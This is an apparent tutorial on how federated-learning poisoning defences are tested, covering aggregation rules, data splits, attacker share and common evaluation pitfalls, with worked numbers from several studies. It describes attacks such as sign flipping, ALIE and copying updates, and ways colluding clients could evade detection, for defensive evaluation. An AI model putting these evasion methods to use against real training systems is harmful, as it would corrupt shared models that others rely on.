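# Testing defences against poisoning in federated learning: how simulation settings and round counts produce false conclusions, and how to run a fair comparison

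## What a test of a federated defence measures

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server. The server combines the changes into a shared model and sends it back to the clients. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field, name three deployments: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation in Apple's Siri, and credit rating of small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank.

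The server cannot inspect clients' training data, so it has little information for distinguishing a client that sends a harmful update from an honest client with unusual data. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences and almost always test them in simulation, where one program runs the server, the clients and the attacker. The experimenter decides how to divide the data, what the attacker knows and when training stops.

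### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server picks n clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers θₜ. Client k works on its own data and returns an update Δₖ, a list of the same length. The server then computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · A(Δ₁, …, Δₙ)

where η is the server's step size and A is the aggregation rule, the formula that turns many updates into one. The undefended baseline for A is plain averaging, usually with more weight for clients that hold more data. Many defences replace A, or change the list of updates that goes into it.

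The number of clients in each round depends on the kind of federation. A cross-silo federation has up to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and all of them take part in every round. A cross-device federation has thousands of phones or more, and the server samples a few each round. With 1,000 clients and ten sampled per round, a given client takes part about once in a hundred rounds.

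*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the two training algorithms that nearly all later tests use. In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient gₖ, the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest, and the server takes one step in the opposite direction, so Δₖ = −gₖ. In FedAvg, each client makes E passes (local epochs) over its data in batches of B examples, taking one small step per batch, and Δₖ is the model it ends with minus the model it received. A client with 600 images, five epochs and batches of ten takes 300 steps per round, compared with one in FedSGD.

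The choice between FedSGD and FedAvg greatly changes how many rounds training takes. McMahan and colleagues divided MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, among 100 clients, let ten take part in each round, and counted the rounds a small neural network needed to reach 99% accuracy. When the data were IID, meaning that clients' data did not differ systematically, FedSGD took 626 rounds and FedAvg, with the 300 local steps just described, took 20. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, FedSGD took 483 rounds and FedAvg took 229. Each round gives an attacker another chance to send an update, so an attacker typically gets more chances before training ends in a test with FedSGD.

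### What the attacker wants

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through a client's data or update. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor leaves the model working normally except on inputs that carry a trigger the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

An attacker can corrupt either the training data or the updates that clients send. In data poisoning, malicious clients follow the training procedure correctly but use corrupted data. The standard example is label flipping. In one version, for a dataset of ten digits, every 0 is relabelled as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on. In model poisoning, malicious clients alter their updates before sending them. They can send random noise, or flip the sign of an honest update and scale it up, without knowing anything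 about the other clients or the defence. Stronger attacks use estimates of what honest clients will send, and an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence under test.

### Five families of defence

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a single faulty machine can skew plain averaging arbitrarily. For a model with one parameter, suppose five clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 20, and the last client is malicious. The average of the four honest values is 1.05, but the plain average of all five is 4.84. The attacker could have produced any other average by sending a different number.

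**Trimming and medians.** Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a fraction β at each end and averages the rest. With β = 1/5, the server drops 0.8 and 20 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which gives 1.13. The median of all five values is 1.1.

The attacker can still shift the result a little. Whatever number the fifth client sends, the trimmed mean stays between 0.97 and 1.13, at most 0.08 away from the honest average. If the honest clients had differed three times as much (0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8, with the same average), the attacker could have shifted it by 0.25. The limit on the damage thus depends on how alike the honest clients are, which the experimenter decides in a simulation. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) also states that the rule's guarantee requires the server to drop at least as many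 values at each end as there are malicious clients. An experimenter can give the server the number of malicious clients, but the operator of a real system has to guess it.

**Selecting close updates.** *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced Krum, which picks one whole update and discards the rest. The intuition, in the account in *Cronus* (2019), is that honest updates lie close to each other. If at most f of the n updates are malicious, the server gives each update the score

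s(i) = the sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ

and takes the update with the lowest. In the example, with f = 1, each update's score covers its two nearest neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.05, the value 20 scores about 707, and the server takes one of the tied pair. The restriction to near neighbours matters. If the score covered all updates, some malicious clients could drag the average away and another could send exactly that average, which would then win. Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3. A variant, multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Practitioners often prefer it, although Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, were the first to prove that it is robust.

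**Clipping norms.** The server sets a maximum length for updates and shrinks any that exceed it, without changing their direction. With a limit of 2, the malicious update shrinks from 20 to 2, and the average of the five updates falls to 1.24. Clipping does not change malicious updates that stay under the limit.

**Comparing with trusted data.** In FLTrust, the server computes an update from a small dataset of its own. Each client then receives a trust score based on how similar its update is to the server's (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025, *Decoding FL Defenses*). Khan and colleagues preferred to study defences that don't need such a dataset, because a server may not have one in practice.

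**Detecting and removing clients.** FLDetector uses each client's history, whereas the trimmed mean uses only the values from a single round. The server predicts each client's next update from that client's previous update and the recent movement of the shared model. It measures how far the actual update is from the prediction, combines these distances over several rounds into a suspicion score, and clusters the clients by score. If it finds a suspicious cluster, it removes those clients and restarts training. The method needs a steady record of each client, so it lacks the data it needs when a phone takes part only once in a hundred rounds.

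### The measures

Clean accuracy is the shared model's accuracy on test data when nobody attacks. Accuracy under attack is that accuracy when malicious clients take part in training. Neither measure is enough to judge a defence by itself. Yin and colleagues note, for example, that malicious clients cannot affect a server that always outputs zero, but such a server is useless.

A test of an aggregation rule needs four measurements, the accuracy of plain averaging and of the defence, each with and without the attack. Suppose plain averaging reaches 85% without an attack and 40% with one, while the defence reaches 80% and 70%. The defence then lowers accuracy by five points when there is no attack and raises it by thirty points when there is one. If plain averaging had also reached 70% under the same attack, the defence would not have improved accuracy at all.

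Accuracy under attack is almost useless for measuring backdoors, because the attacker wants the model to do well on ordinary inputs. The relevant measure is the attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model misclassifies in the way the attacker wants. An unattacked model also misclassifies some of these inputs in that way, so the rate needs a baseline too.

Defences that remove clients need two further measures. The false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that the defence flags as malicious. The miss rate, which most papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of malicious clients that it fails to flag. A detector that flags every client has a miss rate of zero, so neither rate alone shows that a detector works. Equal rates can also correspond to very different numbers of clients. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls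 of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, considered 300 clients, 60 of them malicious, and a detector with both rates at 0.5. Such a detector misses 30 malicious clients and removes 120 honest ones.

"False positive" has two meanings in this subject. In detection, it is an honest client that the detector removes, such as a hospital that treats an unusual group of patients and so may send updates unlike anyone else's. These removals count towards the false-positive rate. A false-positive conclusion is a researcher's incorrect finding that a defence works, or beats another, in the setting claimed. Someone who tests the trimmed mean on MNIST alone and declares it robust for image recognition in general has drawn such a conclusion, since the rule did far worse on harder images when Khan and colleagues re-ran it. Either error can occur without the other, so a defence that never flags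 an honest client can still have a good reputation because it was tested on an easy dataset.

### How fifty papers tested their defences

Khan and colleagues recorded the experimental setup in each of 50 papers that propose defences. Their 2023 workshop paper covered the training algorithm, dataset, division of the data, and attack. In the extended version of 2025, they added the type of federation and the scoring method, and identified six pitfalls.

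| Pitfall | What the survey found in the 50 papers | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | About 30% rely on MNIST alone | The model may withstand the attack without any help from the defence |
| Similar clients | About 50% use IID data | Honest updates cluster, and malicious ones stand out |
| Slow algorithm | About 40% use FedSGD | The attacker gets more rounds, and the damage grows |
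| Limited settings | Only 24% test cross-device federations | Attacker shares and storage needs may be unrealistic at scale |
| Simple attacks | About 40% use only attacks such as noise or label flipping | The defence never meets an attacker who tries to evade it |
| Global scoring | Only 4% report results per client | An average hides the clients for whom the model fails |

Some of these pitfalls, such as easy data, similar clients and weak attacks, make a defence look stronger than it is. Others can make it look more necessary than it is. FedSGD tends to do this by making the attack look more damaging, including to the undefended model. In the workshop paper, Khan and colleagues complain that many authors use slow algorithms to motivate their proposals. A small federation can also exaggerate the need for a defence, because an attacker who controls a fifth of a hundred clients is far easier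 to imagine than one who controls a fifth of several hundred thousand phones.

The 2025 paper states that around 30% of the works use only MNIST, but the classification table in the workshop paper lists 35 of the 50 as using MNIST and only about seven as using nothing else. The workshop paper's text states that 30% base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, which is more consistent with the table. The table supports the figures for IID data and FedSGD better, with 22 papers using IID data and 20 using FedSGD. Some entries rest on judgement, because Khan and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the pseudocode when a paper did not name it.

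Both versions classify the same fifty papers, the latest from 2023, so the percentages describe an older literature than the extended version's date suggests. The habits have probably not disappeared, since Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that most studies still evaluate attacks and defences in isolation and with inconsistent settings. The percentages also don't measure how many results are wrong. A defence tested only on IID data may work well on other data, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does. To find out whether these choices matter, Khan and colleagues re-ran three defences (the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack) and found cases in which changing a setting reversed the conclusion.

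The survey did not record how many times each paper repeated its experiment with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the sampling of clients. It also did not record the horizon, the number of rounds each simulation ran. The slow-algorithm pitfall is related to the horizon, since FedSGD usually needs more rounds, but a paper can use FedAvg and still stop before a slow attack has had time to work. A paper could therefore avoid all six pitfalls and still rank two defences based on one lucky run or on the round at which the simulation happened to stop.

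## Choosing the dataset and dividing it among clients

Most simulations divide a public image dataset among virtual clients. The choice of dataset and the method of dividing it can each determine whether a defence appears to work.

### Easy datasets

Khan and colleagues trained models with FedAvg on several image datasets, used the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule and gave an attacker 20% of the clients. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the MNIST loss at two points, from 98% to 96%, which is still small.)

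FedRecover, the method for repairing a model after an attack, showed the same pattern. It raised accuracy on MNIST from 80% to 91%, one point below the original model, but on CIFAR-10 the repaired model stayed 19 points below the original.

Khan and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, so a model can be damaged a fair amount before it starts to confuse them. But the CIFAR-10 runs also used a different neural network and different training settings, so the gap may not be due to task difficulty alone. The comparison also doesn't include plain averaging under the same attack, so it doesn't show how much of the good MNIST result is due to the trimmed mean.

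Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) ran that comparison with a different attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Five of the 25 clients were malicious, and all five copied one honest client's update. On MNIST with IID data, plain averaging reached 93.2% accuracy, and none of the four defences did better.

Poisoning can do serious damage on MNIST, however. Zhang and colleagues ran a benchmark with FedSGD that included MinSum, an attack that keeps malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other. MinSum lowered average MNIST accuracy from 96.9% to 87.9% when the data were IID, and from 93.7% to 26.0% when the digits were divided unevenly among the clients. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy only from 63.0% to 50.6%. These figures are averages over all the aggregation rules in the benchmark, but they show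 that an attack can reduce accuracy more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

Running the attack against plain averaging first is a better check than relying on the dataset's reputation. If accuracy hardly changes, that combination of data, division and attack can't show whether a defence works.

### Two ways to divide a dataset

For an IID division, the experimenter shuffles the images and deals them out equally. For an uneven one, most authors use either the Fang split or the Dirichlet split. A simple example is 300 images, 100 each of cats, dogs and horses, divided among six clients.

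The Fang split has three steps.

1. Form as many groups of clients as there are classes. Here clients 1 and 2 form the cat group, 3 and 4 the dog group, and 5 and 6 the horse group.
2. Send each image to the group for its own class with probability b, the bias, and to each of the other groups with probability (1 − b)/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. With b = 0.8, about 80 cats go to the cat group and ten to each of the others.
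3. Within each group, deal the images out at random.

Khan and colleagues print the second probability as b/(C − 1), but the probabilities then don't add up to one.

In the Dirichlet split, which has no groups, the experimenter draws a set of random shares for each class, one per client, from a Dirichlet distribution. The shares are positive and add up to one, and each client receives its share of the class's images. The parameter alpha controls how uneven the shares are. If alpha is very large, every client gets nearly the same number of cat images, and if it is very small, a single client gets nearly all of them.

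The table shows the expected result of the Fang split and one possible draw of the Dirichlet split with a small alpha.

| Client | Fang, b = 0.8 (cats, dogs, horses) | Total | Dirichlet, small alpha (cats, dogs, horses) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 5, 5 | 50 | 70, 0, 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 40, 5, 5 | 50 | 20, 5, 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 5, 40, 5 | 50 | 6, 0, 85 | 91 |
| 4 | 5, 40, 5 | 50 | 3, 55, 0 | 58 |
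| 5 | 5, 5, 40 | 50 | 1, 38, 5 | 44 |
| 6 | 5, 5, 40 | 50 | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |

Under the Fang split, every client closely resembles another and has the same amount of data. Under the Dirichlet split, no two clients match, some lack whole classes, and client 6 has almost no data. Khan and colleagues found the same differences when they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients. With the Fang split, nearly all clients had about 500 images, and all had every class unless the bias was as high as 0.9. With the Dirichlet split, the numbers of images and classes varied widely, which is closer to what they saw in real federated data.

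Many papers describe either arrangement only as "non-IID", which leaves out most of what a reader needs. Even the name of the split and its parameter are not always enough, because two papers can both report alpha = 0.5 and have very different clients. For example, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dirichlet split in which each client draws its own class proportions. This method can give every client the same number of images, which the class-by-class version above does not do.

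Dang and colleagues recommend reporting a direct measure of heterogeneity along with the method used to divide the data. One measure they suggest is the earth mover's distance, the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. If all classes are treated as equally far apart, the distance between a client's class proportions and those of the whole dataset is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for a client whose proportions match the whole dataset's and 0.9 for a client with only one of ten equally common classes.

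For ten classes, the Fang split with bias b gives an expected distance of b − 0.1. A bias of 0.1 therefore gives an IID split, although it looks like mild heterogeneity. For a Dirichlet split in which each client draws its own class proportions, the average distance is about 0.46 for alpha = 0.5 and 0.71 for alpha = 0.1. Drawing the proportions class by class instead gives similar values when there are many clients.

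### The same attack under both splits

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, using both splits and the same attack. The last column adds the distances just described.

| Split | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average label distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, bias 0.1 | 89% | 84% | 0 |
| Fang, bias 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 0.80 |
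| Dirichlet, alpha 0.5 | 88% | 80% | about 0.46 |
| Dirichlet, alpha 0.1 | 86% | 59% | about 0.71 |

Without an attack, accuracy in the two strongly heterogeneous settings differs by only two points, with the Dirichlet split slightly ahead. Under attack, the Dirichlet split falls 16 points behind. A stronger attack, which adjusts its malicious updates to the data in every round, lowers accuracy at alpha = 0.1 to 51%. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how badly a split will weaken the defence.

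The rows for mild heterogeneity aren't a fair comparison, because the Fang split is effectively IID and the Dirichlet split is not. The rows for strong heterogeneity are more informative. There, the Fang split is more extreme by label distance, yet the trimmed mean performs much better on it. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the way the Fang split groups clients. With a bias of 0.9, clients differ greatly between groups but hardly at all within a group, whereas each Dirichlet client differs from all the others. The unequal amounts of data may also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

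Suppose the model has one parameter, and four honest clients send updates of −1, 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5, which average 1.05. A fifth, malicious client can send −1, which has the opposite sign to their average but is identical to an honest client's update. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, 3.5 and one of the −1s, and averages the rest to 0.23, so the model moves less than a quarter as far as it should. If the honest clients had sent values between 0.8 and 1.3, the malicious −1 would have stood out, and the server would have dropped it.

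Several attacks scale their malicious updates to the spread among honest updates. A Little Is Enough (ALIE), for example, shifts the mean of the honest updates by a chosen number of standard deviations. When the honest clients' data differ more, the standard deviation is larger, so a shift of the same number of standard deviations does more harm.

### Damage without an attacker

Heterogeneity can also make a defence harmful when nobody attacks. In a simple example adapted from Karimireddy and colleagues, six of eleven clients send −1 and five send +1, so the average is close to zero. The median and Krum both give −1, because each rule returns the majority's value and ignores the minority's.

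In one experiment, 20 honest clients trained on MNIST with no attacker, and each digit class was smaller than the one before. With IID data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 98.0% and the median 97.7%. With data divided by class, plain averaging stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned the most common digits at the expense of the rest. Centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from the previous round's result, still reached 98.8%.

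The copying attack exploits this weakness, though it is harmless with IID data. The attackers send copies of one honest client's update, which makes the group of clients with similar updates look larger than it is. With heterogeneous data and five copying clients out of 25, accuracy was 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, compared with 92.7% with plain averaging. The defences caused this loss of accuracy, even on a dataset that is expected to make them look good.

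### How much robustness is possible

No aggregation rule can remove part of this weakness. Suppose one of five clients is malicious, client 1 sends 4 and the others send 0. The honest average is 1 if client 5 is malicious and 0 if client 1 is. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so its output is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. If client 1 had sent 8, this unavoidable error would have been 1.

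Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this kind of argument into a general limit. Earlier theory, including that of Karimireddy and colleagues, assumed a fixed ceiling on how much honest gradients differ, whatever the model's current parameters. Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for fitting a straight line. In their example one client's gradient equals the parameter θ and the other's is always zero, so the difference grows without limit as θ grows. They therefore let the ceiling rise with the size of the average gradient:

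average over honest clients of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖²

Here Lᵢ is the loss (the training error) of client i, L is the average loss of the honest clients, G is the part of the disagreement that remains even at the best model, and B is the rate at which disagreement grows away from it. With f malicious clients out of n, they proved that an algorithm can guarantee a loss within ε of the best possible only if

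f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where μ describes how sharply the loss curves. When B = 0, the first condition is the familiar requirement that fewer than half the clients be malicious. When B² = 1 the limit falls to a third, and when B² = 3 it falls to a fifth. The usual test with 20% malicious clients would then already be at the point where no algorithm can promise anything. The second condition tightens well before that. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the fraction in front of G² is 1/3 when B² = 0 and 1 when B² = 2, so the unavoidable error triples.

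The proof assumes that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single minimum. Neural network losses don't have that shape, so the formula doesn't give the breaking point of a CIFAR-10 test. The limit is also a worst case over all problems with the given G and B. Allouah and colleagues themselves trained a simple regression model with three malicious clients and seven honest ones, each holding a single data point, and still got good results against four attacks.

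The argument also assumes that the server has only the information the clients send. A server with its own representative dataset could tell the two cases in the example apart. FLTrust's server has such a dataset, so comparing FLTrust with a rule that lacks one partly compares the information available to each server.

Some methods try to reduce heterogeneity before aggregation. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server shuffles the updates into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages. With buckets of size s, the variance among honest averages falls by a factor of s, but the malicious share can grow by the same factor. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 and buckets of two, up to 20 of the 50 averages (40%) are corrupt. Krum's guarantee requires a malicious share below a quarter, so when 20% of clients are malicious, the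 method's formula sets the bucket size to one and no updates are averaged together.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random buckets aren't guaranteed to reduce heterogeneity in every round, and that the attacker can do the most harm in rounds where they don't. Its alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself.

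### Defences that change places

If heterogeneity hurt all defences equally, a test on IID data would still rank them correctly. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it doesn't. They ran 17 defences and plain averaging on MNIST with FedSGD, once with IID data and once with a Dirichlet split at alpha = 0.5. The table gives each rule's average accuracy over eight model-poisoning attacks. (The averages seem to include the run without an attack, since only then do they agree with the benchmark's results for each attack.)

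| Rule | IID | Rank of 17 | Dirichlet 0.5 | Rank of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 1 | 88.3% | 1 |
| DnC | 95.1% | 2 | 66.1% | 3 |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 3 | 55.0% | 5 |
| Median | 91.9% | 4 | 52.3% | 7 |
| FoolsGold | 85.1% | 6 | 81.1% | 2 |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 7 | 61.8% | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 11 | 39.8% | 15 |
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | – | 47.0% | – |

With IID data, the top three defences are within a point of each other, so a reader could reasonably pick any of them. With the Dirichlet split, 33 points separate FLTrust from FLAME. DnC finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops the updates farthest out along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, keeps the main group, clips its updates and adds noise. Both treat unusual updates as suspect, including those that honest clients send because their data is unusual.

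FoolsGold, by contrast, reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, on the theory that honest clients differ and an attacker's clients act alike. When the data changes from IID to the Dirichlet split, FoolsGold loses only four points and moves from sixth to second, while the trimmed mean goes from slightly better than no defence to seven points worse. Of the 17 defences, 12 beat plain averaging with IID data and nine with the Dirichlet split. Clean accuracy, averaged over the rules, falls only from 96.9% to 93.7%.

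The new order isn't a general ranking for heterogeneous data either. When clients took several local steps per round, FoolsGold fell from 73.4% with IID data to 41.5% with the Dirichlet split. On CIFAR-10 with several local steps, alpha = 0.5 made little difference to many defences. DnC went from 76.5% to 75.4%, and the trimmed mean from 64.1% to 64.3%. The severity of the test at a given alpha can therefore vary widely between set-ups.

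Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, proposed a defence for strong heterogeneity that combines the two views of similarity. For each client the server computes

score = 1/(sum of squared distances to its middle neighbours) × (standard deviation ÷ length of the mean, over its f closest updates, its own included)

The first factor rewards updates that lie near others, but leaves out the very nearest and the farthest. The second penalises updates whose close neighbours are suspiciously alike. The server discards the f updates with the lowest scores and takes a weighted average of the rest.

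One experiment compared ProDiGy with five other defences on CIFAR-10, using ten clients, three of them malicious. The other defences were strengthened with nearest-neighbour mixing. The table shows runs with ten local steps per round and local momentum, which means that each client sends a running average of its recent updates. "Worst attack" is the lowest accuracy across five attacks. Random guessing gives 10%.

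| Rule | IID, no attack | IID, worst attack | Dirichlet 0.1, no attack | Dirichlet 0.1, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.1% | 10.0% | 69.9% | 10.0% |
| Median | 85.2% | 80.6% | 76.9% | 15.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 85.0% | 80.6% | 77.0% | 11.3% |
| Krum | 84.9% | 79.9% | 70.1% | 18.8% |
| Centred clipping | 84.8% | 37.8% | 76.5% | 25.5% |
| ProDiGy | 85.0% | 80.1% | 66.2% | 46.7% |

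An experimenter who used only IID data would conclude that ProDiGy and the trimmed mean perform about equally well. With the Dirichlet split, ProDiGy's worst case is 35 points better than the trimmed mean's, but it scores about 11 points lower when nobody attacks.

Its worst attack is sign flipping, in which malicious clients reverse their own updates. Under that attack in this setting, plain averaging reaches 64.0% accuracy and beats every defence, including ProDiGy at 46.7%. Ergisi and colleagues suggest that this happens because averaging favours no direction, while the defences sometimes treat malicious updates as honest. Without momentum, plain averaging falls to 10.0% and ProDiGy reaches 61.5%.

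ProDiGy's success is also partly due to how the attacks work. In ALIE and one other family of attacks in the comparison, all three malicious clients send the same update. The standard deviation among identical updates is zero, so each gets a score of zero and the server discards it. An attacker who knew this could make the copies slightly different. Ergisi and colleagues leave the best strategy for colluding attackers to future work, so the comparison shows that ProDiGy handles these attacks under strong heterogeneity, but not how it would perform against an attack designed to defeat it. They also don't report how much the results of this comparison varied between repeated runs, and with only ten clients, a single Dirichlet draw can change the results a great deal.

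### Naturally divided data

Some datasets are already divided by the person who produced each example, and each person becomes one client. FEMNIST contains about 670,000 handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, written by about 3,400 people. StackOverflow, a text dataset, contains about 136 million training examples from 342,477 users of the programming site.

Clients in such data differ in ways that the synthetic splits don't reproduce. The Fang and Dirichlet splits change which classes a client has, and sometimes how much data, but one client's pictures of cats look like another's. In FEMNIST, different people write the same letter differently. Dang and colleagues list other ways clients can differ. They can label the same kind of input differently, as two hospitals might when grading the same scan, or their data can change with time and place.

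Ergisi and colleagues repeated their comparison on FEMNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious, and three seeds. Without momentum, the trimmed mean reached 88.1% accuracy without an attack and 6.2% under ALIE, while ProDiGy never fell below 77.5%. The large worst-case gap therefore also appears with real differences in handwriting, but ProDiGy's loss of clean accuracy does not, since it reached 87.9% without an attack. With momentum, plain averaging again beat every defence under sign flipping, reaching 81.0% compared with 74.7% for the best defence.

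Using a natural dataset can also change whether a detector appears to work. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector against an attack that was not designed to evade it. FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST.

Natural data can't isolate the cause of such a change, however. FEMNIST differs from MNIST in its number of classes, its amount of data and its writers all at once, and an experimenter can't vary the heterogeneity while keeping the rest the same. A synthetic split makes this possible. If a defence fails at alpha = 0.1 and works at alpha = 10 on the same images with the same network, the division caused the difference, though this doesn't show that any real federation resembles alpha = 0.1.

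Selecting which clients to include can also make naturally divided data less realistic. Khan and colleagues used 300 FEMNIST writers chosen at random, while Ergisi and colleagues kept only writers with at least 350 images, which removed the clients with little data. Both can truthfully report results on FEMNIST, so the dataset's name alone doesn't reveal this difference. However the writers are selected, results on handwriting samples are weak evidence of how a defence would perform in a federation of hospitals.

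### What to fix, vary and report

The experimenter should generate each split once, save it and give each client the same images under every aggregation rule. Otherwise one defence may get an easier split than another. When varying the heterogeneity, the experimenter should also keep the number of clients, the network and the training settings the same. Ergisi and colleagues found that accuracy fluctuated when they changed the number of clients, and attributed this mainly to how much the Dirichlet division changed.

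A fair comparison varies both the difficulty of the dataset and the kind of heterogeneity. Two datasets are a reasonable minimum, provided the attack clearly damages plain averaging on at least one of them. On each, an IID run serves as the control, and Dirichlet splits at three or more values of alpha show where a defence starts to fail. A Dirichlet split with equal amounts of data per client would separate the effect of missing classes from that of unequal size. A Fang split with a high bias adds a case in which every client has others with similar data, and a naturally divided dataset tests whether the findings hold when the differences between clients are not artificial.

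**A paper should report enough detail for readers to recreate its clients.** This includes the version of the split, its parameter, the number of clients, the range of images and classes per client, and any rule for leaving clients out. The paper should also report the average label distance, which takes one line of code to compute. In the Fashion-MNIST comparison, this distance would have shown that the Fang and Dirichlet settings labelled mild were not alike, though it would not have predicted which of the strong settings did more harm.

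The experimenter should also measure how far apart the honest updates are. A simulation has a record of which clients are honest, so the experimenter can compute the average squared distance of their updates from the honest mean and divide it by the squared length of that mean. The larger this ratio, the more easily an attacker can hide a malicious update among the honest ones. The ratio should be recorded at several points in training because it tends to rise late, when the mean update becomes short but the honest updates still differ. A single reading at the start can therefore make a split of the data look safer than it is.

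## Setting the attacker's reach and strength

The more the honest updates vary, the further a malicious update can deviate without standing out, but an attacker may use all of that margin or hardly any of it. The harm done in a simulation depends on four settings: the share of clients the attacker controls, how often the server samples them, what the attacker knows, and how far the malicious updates deviate from honest ones. If a paper reports only "20% malicious clients" and the name of an attack, readers know the first setting but have to guess the other three.

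### Malicious clients in a round

An aggregation rule works only on the updates that arrive in one round, so the number of malicious clients in that round matters more to it than the number in the whole federation. Suppose M of N clients are malicious and the server samples n different clients. The chance that exactly k of them are malicious is

P(k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and its average is nM/N. The table applies it to a common set-up, in which the server samples ten of 100 clients each round.

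| Malicious clients | Average per round | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with four or more | At least one in each of five successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 11% | 61% |

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use two calculations of this kind to argue that papers on attacks assume too powerful an attacker. They calculate that an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients among the ten selected in 99% of rounds must control 71 of the 100 clients. That figure fits sampling with replacement, in which the server could pick the same client twice in one round. Without replacement, 69 are enough. Either way, a paper that puts four malicious clients into every round of ten assumes an attacker who controls about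 70% of the federation.

Their other calculation is more misleading. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds at 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and call it almost impossible. That is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times running, but an attacker with several clients doesn't need the same one each time. With 20 malicious clients, at least one is present in 90% of rounds, and the chance that at least one is present in all of five given rounds is 61%. The objection is sound only for an attacker with a single client or an attack that can't pass from one client to another.

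Chen and colleagues also object to simulations that fix the number of malicious clients in every round. This exaggerates the attack if the fixed number is above the average that random sampling would give. If it equals the average, it can instead flatter the defence. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server uses a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end. With exactly two malicious clients in every round, the rule always drops enough values for its guarantee to hold. With random sampling, three or more malicious clients arrive in 32% of rounds, and the guarantee fails in all of them. (Whether they ever form a majority also depends on how many rounds the simulation runs.)

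Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) point out in *Fake or Compromised?* that the trimmed mean and multi-Krum rely on knowing the number of malicious updates in each round. Under random sampling, that number keeps changing. A fairer simulation gives the server one fixed estimate for the whole run, even if that estimate is wrong in some rounds.

### How large a share is plausible

Khan and colleagues gave the attacker 20% of the clients in most of their experiments because earlier studies had done so. They count about 300,000 clients in StackOverflow, so the attacker would have to control 60,000 devices, which they think is more than an attacker could take over in practice.

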